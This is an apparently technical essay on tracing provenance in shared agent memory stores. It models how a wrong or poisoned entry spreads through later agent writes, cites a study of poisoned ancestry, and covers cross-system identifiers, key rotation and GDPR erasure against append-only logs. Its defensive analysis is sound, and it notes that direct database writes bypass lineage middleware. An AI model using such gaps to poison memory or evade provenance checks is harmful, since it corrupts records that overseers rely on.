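The marked share of the store stays constant when kp = 1, where k is the number of entries an agent reads per write and p is the chance that a mark on any one of them passes to the new entry. The share rises when kp is above 1. When kp is below 1, the number of marks still grows, but more slowly than the store. To keep the share constant, an agent that reads five entries per write can pass on marks from only one of them, on average.

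Suppose one in five entries in view actually influences each new text. The wrong price would then affect about 1,000 entries by the time the store reached a million, but a trace over everything in view would mark 605,000, and more than 99% of those marks would be false. At two minutes per check, reviewing every marked entry would take about 20,000 hours, compared with 33 hours for the affected entries alone.

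A judge that filters the links has to be very accurate. If it keeps 90% of the real links and no false ones, kp falls from 1 to 0.9, and the trace finds about 790 of the 1,000 affected entries. If it also keeps 10% of the false links, p becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The trace then marks about 2,000 entries, so at least half the marks are false.

Reducing k is safer than reducing p by estimation. If agents see two entries per write instead of five, a trace that counts both as sources will mark about 9,900 entries in a store of a million, even with p = 1. Leaving out links to the other three entries causes no misses, because those entries were never in the prompt. But an agent may need information from an entry it no longer sees.

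### What real retrieval would change

The model assumes random and independent draws, a fixed number of parents, the same p for every link, and no deletions. Real searches differ in several ways:

- **Topic.** A search for the part's price mostly returns entries about that part. Marks would quickly fill this topic and reach others more slowly, through general reports and budgets.
- **Shared ancestry.** Five search results on one subject may all come from the same source. They then provide fewer separate chances to pick up a mark than five random entries.
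- **Popular entries.** If every agent reads a team status note and that note gets a mark, most later entries will get one too. If the note stays clean, the damage may remain local.
- **Recency.** Suppose agents read only the latest 1,000 entries. Each entry has k later readers on average before it drops out, so each marked entry leads to about kp new marks. If kp is above 1, marks multiply until they are common among recent entries. If it is below 1, they eventually die out.

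In a long conversation, the model would understate the spread if k counted only the latest search results.

The nearest available measurement comes from the MAP-Graph study, in which Wang and colleagues measured the share of later records with poisoned ancestry in tasks with a poisoned source. The share averaged 25% with MAP-Graph and 62% with their simplified adaptation of MemLineage. Flat tags and separate memories for each agent also gave 25%, so the figure may depend largely on how the tasks are structured. The tasks are also too short to show how the share changes as a store grows.

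### Every write path has to report its parents

These estimates assume that the links reach the store. Entries can come from an agent's memory tool, but also from background summaries, file imports, corrections by people and messages between agents, and each path needs code that reports an entry's parents. A script that writes directly to the database, for example, would bypass MemLineage's middleware.

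The systems also need to agree on names. In the price example, one chain might use four kinds of identifier:

| Item | Where it is | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Price | a table tracked by ProvSQL | a random identifier for the row |
| Budget | MemLineage | the entry's identifier |
| Report | a file tracked by OpenLineage | a namespace and a file location |
| Purchase order | the supplier's ordering system | an order number |

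Somebody has to save the connections between the two systems' records. The budget's parent list must include the row identifier, and the report's lineage event must name the budget in a form that both systems recognize. Otherwise the trace stops between the systems, even if each has a complete record of its own part.

This problem is older than language-model agents. *Ibis*, which describes a provenance manager for systems with several layers, gives the example of a Yahoo news feed. Tracing that one feed from beginning to end could involve half a dozen subsystems, each with its own metadata and way of searching. One subsystem might record rows and another whole tables, so *Ibis* provides a model and a query language for relationships between levels of detail. For agents, the survey by Wang and colleagues finds few formats that cover tool calls, memory, messages and outside actions together,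 and suggests building on PROV and OpenLineage.

Signatures also require the registry to keep agents' old public keys. If a team replaces agent B's key and the registry keeps only the new one, checks on B's older entries will fail, and MemLineage will drop those entries from searches. Teams with copies of the memory on several computers also need a way to agree on the current root of the log, which *MemLineage* does not test.

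### Append-only logs and the duty to erase

An auditor wants a record that nobody can remove, but people may have a legal right to have their data erased, as they do in many circumstances under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Suppose agent A's price note also contains a salesperson's private phone number, and the salesperson asks the team to delete the number.

The hash that MemLineage keeps in its log after a deletion doesn't reveal the phone number by itself. But if the team deleted only the text, anyone who still had the signature, the nonce and the other fields could insert possible phone numbers into the known wording and check which one matched the signature. At the published speeds, testing ten million numbers would take about 15 minutes. The team would have to delete the signature and nonce as well, and check whether the source hash allows similar guesses.

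If the team also deletes the parent list, the note no longer connects its source to the budget. Keeping only the identifiers and links would preserve the path, but the original signature could no longer be used to check them for changes. The survey by Wang and colleagues raises the possibility of protecting a trace's structure separately from its contents. A separate signature on the links could do this and let an auditor detect a missing or reordered entry without seeing the phone number.

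MemLineage's format allows encrypted content, so a team could also give each entry its own encryption key and destroy that key when it has to erase the entry. The signature would still match the encrypted bytes, and copies in backups would become unreadable too. This may or may not satisfy a particular legal duty. Links and times may also be personal data if they show who consulted a record and when.

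The phone number may have spread as well. A forward trace can find summaries that might contain it, but if the trace misses a descendant, personal data stays in the store. Full prompts are a particular problem because, with eight parents per entry, the average entry appears in about eight saved prompts, and removing the number from those prompts means their context hashes no longer match. If the prompts contain references instead of copies, the team can erase the number in one place, but it can then no longer replay those steps exactly.
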